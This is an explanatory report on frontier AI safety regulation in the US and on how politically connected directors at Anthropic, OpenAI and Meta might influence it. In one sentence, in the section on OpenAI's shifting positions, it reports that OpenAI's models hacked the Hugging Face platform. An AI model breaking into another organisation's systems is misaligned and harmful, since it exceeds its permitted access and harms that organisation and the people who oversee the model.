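# Lobbying for frontier AI safety regulation through board members

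## Corporate boards, lobbying and the AI safety rules that developers say they want

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, say they want governments to regulate the technology, and some have put people with government experience on their boards. This raises the practical question of what a well-connected board member can do to advance such regulation, and the ethical question of whether that should worry anyone.

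Frontier safety regulation is the part of AI policy aimed at severe risks from the most capable models, such as helping someone build biological weapons or escaping human control. These rules usually require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. A company's regulatory agenda is the laws and rules it publicly supports or opposes.

A director who knows how legislatures work could help a sound bill pass or help the company shape a bill to suit its own needs, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart. The director may also do neither. People join boards for many reasons, and an appointment alone is not evidence of lobbying.

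### What a board does, and what lobbying means

A company's board of directors oversees the people who run it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves major decisions such as mergers, and should monitor the company's finances and risks. In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, although some AI developers give part of that power to another body. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company. They act as a group, by vote, and a single director ordinarily cannot sign contracts, instruct staff or announce a policy unless the company grants that power.

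Executives run the business day to day, while most outside directors have other work and meet a few times a year. The two groups overlap, because the chief executive usually sits on the board too. Lobbyists, whether on staff or from an outside firm, try to persuade officials and take instructions from whoever pays them. Directors, unlike lobbyists, supervise the company's management, so a director who also argues the company's case in Washington may later have to scrutinise the policy he or she promoted there.

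In ordinary speech, lobbying means trying to influence a law, rule or official decision on someone's behalf. A director who calls a former Senate colleague to ask for an amendment is lobbying in this sense, and so is an executive who writes to a governor. Explaining to management how a committee chair thinks isn't lobbying, because the director isn't communicating with an official, though the advice may make the company's lobbying more effective. Statutes define the term more narrowly and exclude some conduct that most people would call lobbying.

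Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* cites a tally by the group Issue One, which found that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. Any lobbying by a director would add to the professional lobbying these companies already pay for.

### What the state laws require

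As of December 2, 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The binding American rules on frontier AI safety are therefore state laws, and California's came first.

California's first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill (SB) 1047. He said the bill would apply stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom then convened a working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models, according to the analysis *SB 53* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29,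 2025.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises its main duties. AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control. They must also describe how they protect their models from theft. If unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage, they generally have 15 days to alert state regulators, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers who report serious risks (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

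New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 put similar duties on developers of frontier models. In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the common ground in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) as a documented safety framework with public risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane writes that New York adopted California's approach and that Illinois went further by requiring independent verification of key disclosures. He has an interest in presenting the three laws as one emerging standard, and he concedes that legislatures often attach other provisions to win votes.

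The two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate auditors. AB 1405 applies to anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit", a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, these auditors must be on a state register, and they may not review their own earlier work. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-designated "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires developers to commission an audit. A developer that commissions one may gain some protection in court, because under SB 813 the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm that a model caused.

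In an executive order of September 18, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward to 2027. He also asked for recommendations on two further measures: stationing verification organizations inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for their models.

### Federal preemption and the White House accord

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A developer that asks for federal rules may be asking for rules that add to state laws or for rules that replace them, and the two requests can sound identical in a press release.

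The main attempts to override state AI laws have so far failed in Congress or bypassed it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides some state laws where the two conflict. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither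 a president nor an agency can erase state law in this way.

Pressure short of a lawsuit may have had more effect. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate after the letter, though the timing alone does not prove that the letter was the cause.

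The central proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combines frontier safety duties with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because its preemption is so broad. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter opposing the bar on state laws.

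On July 23 the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same framework. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the auditors, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), so anyone trying to shape federal frontier rules would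 have good reason to lobby that official.

Section 9(b) of the July bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. Those are the core subjects of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and on November 19 Trahan released an outline that replaces the July clause with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. They also report a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. The full revised text was still unpublished at the end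 of November. A bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes in January, so supporters will probably have to introduce it again. Any version will need either the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to curb state AI laws or enough votes to override his veto.

The case for a single national rule has some merit. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. His association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 deserves less weight, because it depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Fiefia, on the same panel, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected that a three-year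 freeze would outlast the technology it was meant for.

Separately from these bills, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives boards an explicit role in AI safety, but it has no legal force, so no regulator can penalise a company that neglects it.

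### Where each developer stands

A company can say that AI needs rules without supporting any particular rule. Such a statement commits it to little, because it can still object to each bill. Endorsing a specific bill is a firmer commitment, especially before the vote, when legislators can cite the endorsement and the company may have to comply with the bill if it passes.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 meets that standard. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three days before an Assembly committee hearing and three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones but that AI would advance before Washington reached consensus. It had been less supportive of the earlier SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about that bill because its precise testing requirements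 could be too rigid and soon become outdated. He liked SB 53 in part because it treats large and small companies differently. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark again called for federal standards while welcoming California's.

OpenAI's position has shifted further. On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. In the letter, which does not name SB 53, he warned against duplicate rules that could make California lag behind other states. Fortune (2025) reported when the bill was signed that OpenAI "did not endorse" it. A year later, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in the same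 magazine that the company had lobbied against it.

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was praising SB 53, though in April it had backed a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday. In July Lehane commended the California, New York and Illinois measures as steps towards a national standard, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism", while warning states against "policy creep". On August 21 the company asked California to toughen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security. OpenAI's own models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. That incident is a plausible reason both for a sincere change of mind and for wanting to look responsible.

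On September 9, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed two audit bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills it was now supporting, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Both audit bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed them the same day. The endorsement could have reassured Newsom if he was considering a veto, but it came too late to win votes in the legislature, and neither law forces OpenAI to hire an auditor. The company had more at stake in supporting SB 315, which includes compulsory verification. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which is true of 2026 but seems inconsistent with the company's position in 2025.

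Lehane was less specific about federal legislation. In July he had described many provisions of the Obernolte-Trahan draft as "worthy of support", and in September he said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Neither statement commits the company to a particular text or to a position on whether stronger state laws should survive.

Google, Meta and xAI all signed the September accord, which does not commit them to support any of the five state laws or the FRONTIER Act. The proposals that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published in July 2026 were also a general call, which Lehane welcomed as a contribution to international standards. Trade associations oppose bills that individual developers support or take no position on. The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 and AB 1405, arguing that a California-only audit regime would add to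 regulatory fragmentation, but an association's position does not show what each member thinks.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, went to court. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a broader law than the frontier safety measures, and the Justice Department brought a suit as well. Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled, and on May 14, 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to consumers, which Butler's group says removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

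## Who counts as a politically connected director, and who holds such seats at AI companies

A politically connected director is a company board member who holds or has held public office, or who has close working ties to current officeholders. Public office here means an elected or senior appointed position, including judgeships and military commands but not junior civil service jobs. Close working ties come from working directly with officeholders, for example on their staff or on a presidential transition team. Donating to a politician or being married to one does not create such a tie, though marriage can raise separate conflicts of interest.

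The definition is based on a person's position and career, regardless of what they later do for the company. It also treats former Republican and Democratic aides alike, although they usually know different people in government and an election can change whose contacts are in power.

### How directors differ from trustees, advisers, executives, lobbyists and donors

Frontier AI developers bring in people with government experience as board members and in several other roles. The table gives the usual position for each role, though a contract or a company's charter can change it.

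| Role | Who appoints them | Whom they owe duties to | Vote on company decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director | Shareholders, or another body with the right to fill seats | The company; at a public benefit corporation, directors must also balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose | Yes, one vote among several |
| Trustee (Anthropic only) | The existing trustees | The Trust and its purpose, which is to keep the company balancing profit and mission | No, but trustees elect and remove a majority of directors |
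| Advisory council member | Usually management | Whatever the contract specifies, commonly little beyond confidentiality | No |
| Policy executive | The chief executive or another senior manager | The company, as an officer or employee | Not on the board, unless also a director |
| Registered lobbyist | The company or lobbying firm that hires them | The client or employer | No |
| Political donor | Nobody | Nobody, by virtue of donating | No |

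These duties matter most when the company's interests and the public's diverge. Suppose a proposed audit rule would make a catastrophic accident less likely but would cost a developer a year's profit. A lobbyist told to oppose the rule has to do so or give up the client. A director can urge the board to support it, and at a public benefit corporation the law requires the board to weigh the public purpose as well as the lost profit. But a director who loses the argument usually has no authority to back the rule before Congress in the company's name.

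### Who elects the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Ordinary shareholders do not have the final say over who sits on the board at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26 for its planned stock market listing, describes two kinds of board seat. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority. Stockholders elect the others, but an entity owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each co-founder still with the company gets an equal say in how the entity votes. Public investors therefore won't be able to elect a director against the founders' wishes.

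Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, as the company's outside counsel, that the trustees would gain the right to elect a majority of the board over time. The trustees' appointees became a majority in 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits, and that the company pays them only for their time.

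The trustees' only formal power is to choose directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, although they could replace directors who refused to do so. The Trust's control of the board may not be secure either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if they vote with employees, who will receive their own special class of stock.

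Management will also have a formal role in finding candidates. Because the Trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules, including the one that requires independent directors to run the nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by the Utah news outlet KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. So an outsider cannot assume that every new director reached the board without management's help, even though the trustees are independent.

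The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so investors have no vote at either level. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the custody bank BNY joined both in July. Taylor therefore belongs to the body that fills his own seat at OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect other people to that company's board.

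### Chris Liddell at Anthropic

Chris Liddell is the clearest current example of a politically connected director at a frontier AI developer. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 13 that he had joined its board. He was a deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term and also directed the American Technology Council, which worked to modernise government technology. His White House work was closer to AI policy than most jobs there, because he coordinated policy and helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory initiatives (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). He has also worked on several presidential transition teams and written a book about transitions.

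The Examiner presents his appointment in the context of a public quarrel in October 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fearmongering" over an essay about unpredictable AI systems. Anthropic was also increasing its lobbying at the time. A Republican who knew how the White House worked could plausibly help a company that the administration's AI adviser had just attacked.

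But Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper before he held any of these government posts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) introduced him as a finance executive who had played a key role in taking General Motors public, and mentioned his government service second. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus four months after he joined, and a company preparing one of the largest stock market listings in history had good reason to want him whatever his politics. Anthropic could have wanted him for both reasons, and neither article reports that he has lobbied for the company.

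Liddell's documented work on the board is oversight, as he and Narasimhan make up its safety and risk committee, according to KSL. If he did promote frontier safety regulation in Washington, he would be advocating rules on a subject where he also has special responsibility for checking the company's own conduct.

Accounts differ on whether the Trust or the stockholders chose Liddell. Anthropic's announcement says only that both elect the board, and the cover of the prospectus describes the two kinds of seat without matching them to names. When Narasimhan joined, the board had seven members and Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority, which means at least four. Narasimhan was one. In Anthropic's January announcement of a new trustee, the Trust's chair credited it with appointing two more, the software executive Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.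 The Trust must therefore also have appointed at least one of Liddell, the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, an investor whose firm led an early funding round.

The Trust probably appointed Liddell, because the other three were already directors before it began filling seats. This is not established, since the Trust could have taken over a seat that a founder already held, and thezvi describes one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the rest. If the Trust did appoint him, people with no financial stake in Anthropic put him on the board, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely. They could still have valued his connections, because trustees who believe in the company's mission may want it to have influence in Washington.

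Two of his fellow directors fall just outside the definition. Narasimhan formerly chaired the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's main lobbying group in Washington, and remains on its board. That experience may be as useful in a campaign for legislation as time in government, but he has not held public office, and leading a trade association does not by itself establish a close working tie to any particular official. Hastings, the lead independent director, has given heavily to Democratic candidates, but donations alone do not meet the definition.

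### Directors at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has had politically connected directors for longer than Anthropic. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas, joined its board in 2021, a few months after leaving the House, and left in 2023 when he ran for president. Larry Summers, Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton and later Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, joined in November 2023, when OpenAI rebuilt its board after briefly dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman. Summers resigned in November 2025.

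Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after he stepped down as head of both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. The company put him on the board's safety and security committee and emphasised his knowledge of cybersecurity. As with Liddell, there is an obvious explanation for the appointment besides political access. An AI developer needs to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and few people know more about how such thefts happen. More of the officials he had worked with were probably still in their posts when he joined than was true for Summers, who had left the White House more than a decade earlier.

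Paul Christiano is the hardest case to classify. He is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI early in his career and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation while still advising the centre, recusing himself from some matters because the two roles conflict. Advising the centre may not count as holding public office, but it gives him close working ties to officials. The Foundation is OpenAI's nonprofit parent and does not run the business itself, but it appoints the company's directors, so it makes sense to count him.

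Christiano's position differs from the others' because his government work is current. Liddell and Nakasone can offer a company their knowledge of how officials think, and perhaps an introduction, while Christiano advises a body that evaluates the models OpenAI builds. This creates a sharper conflict of interest, which the recusals are meant to contain. The conflict does not show that he has used either role to help the other, and both organisations have a reason to want him apart from his contacts, which is his long record of research on AI risk.

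Dina Powell McCormick was a politically connected director at Meta for about eight months. She had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and had earlier served under George W. Bush. She is married to Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, though she would meet the definition without him. She joined the board in April 2025, left it in December and became Meta's president and vice chairman, a management job, in January 2026. She gave up her board vote but gained staff, a budget and the authority to speak for the company, which would be more useful to someone who wanted to influence policy on Meta's behalf.

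### Anthropic's trustees, and Cuéllar's three roles

Several of the best-known former officials connected with Anthropic have backgrounds that would make a director politically connected, but they have never sat on its board. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined the Trust in July 2026. Anthropic said his judgement would help it anticipate how advanced AI affects workers and economies. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and earlier worked at the State Department, on the National Security Council staff and for Senator John McCain.

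In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) lists the other members as of October: Stubbs, who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. One of the five seats was vacant. Kahn adds that trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effect on society. Trustees can therefore influence the company's regulatory agenda by giving advice or by choosing directors who share their views, but they cannot vote on whether to endorse a bill.

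The vacancy arose because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to join the company's management. Before becoming a trustee, he co-led Newsom's working group on frontier models, whose 2025 study informed SB 53. He joined the Trust in January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed the law, and Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer that August.

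Cuéllar, an Anthropic executive, helped lay the groundwork for a law Anthropic supports, but he did that work for the state before he took either post. The dates therefore don't support the suspicion that the company wrote its own rules. The revolving door is a fair concern in general, since experts may go easy on companies that might later hire them, but the sequence of jobs alone is not evidence that Cuéllar did so.

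Of everyone in this section, Cuéllar has the job that most plainly involves influencing government. He manages relations with Washington and foreign governments and reports to Daniela Amodei, according to a Reuters report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Cuéllar, a Democrat and former Obama aide, is on Anthropic's staff and has the task of finding common ground with the Trump administration, which had restricted the company's models earlier in the year. Anthropic's spokesperson described him as a consensus builder. The former Trump official on the company's board has no announced role in government relations.

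### Advisory councils, hired officials and political spending

A company can get political advice without giving anyone a board seat. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security and public sector advisory council whose members included two former senators, the Republican Roy Blunt and the Democrat Jon Tester, and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary. Members of such a council offer contacts in both parties, but they have no vote and none of a director's legal responsibility for the company, and management is free to ignore them. Anthropic already had this council when Liddell joined its board, so it probably wanted more from him than access to Washington.

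Companies can also employ former officials. Joel Kaplan, whom Meta put in charge of global affairs in January 2025, had been George W. Bush's deputy chief of staff for policy, a job much like the one Liddell held under Trump. Kaplan's job is to advance Meta's position, and he directs its policy staff and reports to its chief executive. Liddell can also advance Anthropic's position, but his job as a director is to vote on the company's strategy and help supervise its chief executive.

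Former officials hired by AI companies do not always work on policy. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead work on socially beneficial uses of its models. Her previous job does not make her a lobbyist, although colleagues who lobby could ask for her advice. The Examiner reports that Anthropic has retained both Republican- and Democrat-backed firms for lobbying.

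Political spending works differently again, because it helps decide who holds office. On February 12, 2026, the day before it announced Liddell's appointment, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. The timing suggests Anthropic was paying close attention to politics that month, but the donation did not give Liddell a role in the group's decisions.

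Leading the Future, a political action committee on the other side of the debate, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favours a light national framework over separate state laws. Both sums date from before most of the 2026 campaign, so they are minimums for the election. Leading the Future's 2025 receipts were two and a half times what OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year.

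An executive's donation is also an unreliable guide to the company's position. Brockman gave to Leading the Future as an individual, and one of the first candidates the group set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI has since praised that act.

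## How a director could advance a company's regulatory agenda

A politically connected director could advise a company on how the government makes decisions, or try to influence those decisions in person. The director could also change what the company asks the government for and how it spends money on politics. Most of this happens in private, and the best-documented recent examples at AI companies involve executives rather than directors.

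### Why companies want government experience on their boards

Management scholars often explain such appointments with resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978. Every company depends on outsiders for things it needs, such as money, parts or legal permission, and tries to reduce the risk of that dependence. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Hillman, Withers and Collins, 2009) reviews the five methods that Pfeffer and Salancik proposed: mergers, joint ventures, choosing directors, political action and replacing executives. A company cannot merge with its regulator, so directors and political action are the more practical methods for dealing with government, and a politically connected director could combine them.

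Frontier AI developers depend heavily on government decisions. In 2026 the Trump administration temporarily banned Anthropic from selling its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreigners, according to Business Standard. Anthropic had no other government to ask for permission, whereas a company that loses a supplier can usually find another. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

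According to the theory, directors can give a company knowledge, legitimacy and access to the people it depends on. *Boardroom Politics under Rising Populism* (2026), a study of Spanish listed companies, distinguishes former politicians' knowledge of government from their contacts in it. For example, a former White House official may know that a bill can die because nobody schedules a vote. That knowledge stays useful for years, whereas a friendship with a congressional committee's staff director helps only while the friend has the job.

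Evidence from professional lobbyists suggests that both connections and expertise matter. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) used US federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 and treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of a connection. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists became more likely to work on defence too, which suggests that they were selling access to that politician. But politicians' ties to lobbyists from the other party were more often with subject specialists, so expertise seems to help people get a hearing across party lines. Unlike these lobbyists, directors serve one company and have other duties, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

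Companies seem to appoint politically connected directors when government matters more to them. Hillman's *Politicians on the Board of Directors* (2005) found more former politicians on the boards of heavily regulated companies than on those of less regulated ones. *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments*, by Levy, Zur and Yoon on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, measured political risk from what companies said on calls with investors. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in this risk raised the likelihood of appointing a connected director by 7.7%. Companies facing this risk preferred people with federal experience to those with state or local government experience.

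### Advice on who decides and when

A director can advise the company's executives and policy staff without involving any official. The director can explain which committee will handle a bill, who will draft the text, when amendments are due, and whether an official who objects in public might accept a small change in private. In *Politically Connected Boards and Corporate Investment Under Policy Uncertainty*, Berchtold, Bowler and colleagues quote a board member on how to foresee the range of possible outcomes and prepare for each. The board member attributed this kind of insight to "years of experience watching the chess pieces move around the board".

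In December 2026, some of a director's most useful advice would be about timing. Sponsors who reintroduce their bills in January can change the text beforehand without a committee vote, so December is a good time for a developer to propose new wording. Democrats will control committees in both chambers, and a director might know which Democratic staff are about to gain influence.

A director's advice can be wrong or out of date. *The Political Duality* (Fuller and Bart, 2020) surveyed 82 Canadian board members and interviewed ten of them about directors from politics or government. The interviewees said that such directors are more useful if they understand how the relevant department works. Someone who spent ten years on farm subsidies might know little about the officials who evaluate AI models. The company's lobbyists may also already know everything the director has to tell them, since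 they follow committees full-time.

### Introductions

A director can introduce an executive to an official, which gives the official some assurance that the meeting is worth having. The executive then has a chance to make the company's case, and the director may stay out of the discussion. An introduction is probably most useful when a company is out of favour or needs to reach a mid-level official who drafts rules and rarely meets chief executives.

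The heads of large developers can often get meetings without a director's help. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that Amodei met Trump administration officials and senators from both parties on December 4, 2025, ten weeks before Liddell joined Anthropic's board. One director whom Fuller and Bart interviewed thought that a powerful former chief executive might have as many political connections as a former politician, unless that politician had been prime minister.

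Contacts also change jobs. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year for a presidential advisory council, and that Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser, planned to leave by the end of the month. The head of policy for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leaving too. A former official who relied on these three would have needed new contacts by the summer, although Sacks could still have offered advice from the council.

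Officials may also be competing with one another. According to the same article, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. In such a dispute, if a director introduces the company to one official, the other could become less willing to help.

### Direct contact with officials

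A director can also make the company's case personally, by phoning an official to ask for an amendment or to explain how a reporting rule would work in practice. The company may get a favourable decision, or at least learn what the official would accept.

Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) describes Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, who is not a director, as instrumental in repairing the company's relations with the administration through several conversations with Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The article does not mention Liddell. Lutnick told Axios that the government now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked". Brown's conversations may have helped the two sides reach an agreement, but they probably would not have been enough without whatever Anthropic agreed to do.

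The person making such a call needs to know what the company will accept. If a director tells a senator's office that the company could accept a 24-hour reporting deadline when its engineers need three days, the policy staff will have to correct the mistake. An interviewee in Fuller and Bart's study thought former elected officials were less discreet than former executives because they were used to speaking their minds and having people listen. Cooling-off rules can also make it illegal for a director who recently left government to contact certain officials.

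### Credibility with one party

A political party may be unwilling to listen to a company even when the company has a good argument. If a respected member of that party joins the board, others in the party may conclude that the company is not simply working for their opponents. The director's reputation may have this effect even if the director contacts no one.

Cuéllar's move into Anthropic's management shows how much this kind of trust can depend on personal relationships. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, told Reuters that Cuéllar, a Democrat, would be "open-minded" to the Trump administration's positions. Cass called him a friend and said the two had organised bipartisan lunch discussions, according to Business Standard. The endorsement is more useful to Anthropic because it comes from a conservative, but Cass is Cuéllar's friend and does not speak for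 the administration.

*Boardroom Politics under Rising Populism* warns that politically connected directors can expose a company to reputational damage and closer regulatory scrutiny when their affiliations no longer fit the political environment. After the November elections, a Republican director would probably be more useful to a company seeking the president's signature than to one seeking a hearing from a Democratic committee chair. Members of the director's own party may also discount what he or she says because the company is now paying him or her.

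Many board members doubt that the benefits outweigh these risks. In Fuller and Bart's survey, 61% said they would rather appoint someone without political or government experience, and interviewees worried that outsiders would suspect the company's motives. The survey is weak evidence about AI developers, because 44% of respondents came mainly from charities and other non-profits and only 15% from publicly traded companies.

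### The company's positions and political budget

A director can influence the company's agenda before anyone outside hears about it. The director might ask management why it opposes an audit requirement, propose that the board review the company's position on a bill, or argue against a donation. If other directors or executives agree, the company's lobbyists will give officials a different message.

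The exact wording of a company's position can affect a bill's chances. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, complains that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047 and then endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. The "mixed feelings" Amodei expressed about SB 1047 are of little use to a sponsor seeking votes, and opponents can quote a company's list of objections even if the company wants the bill to pass in another form. A director could help by persuading management to say "we support this bill if the testing rules change," which gives the sponsor a specific change to negotiate.

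A director of a public benefit corporation can also appeal to the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's prospectus gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could argue that this purpose requires the company to support a costly safety rule. The purpose would not settle the argument, because another director could reply that the rule would hand the market to less careful competitors.

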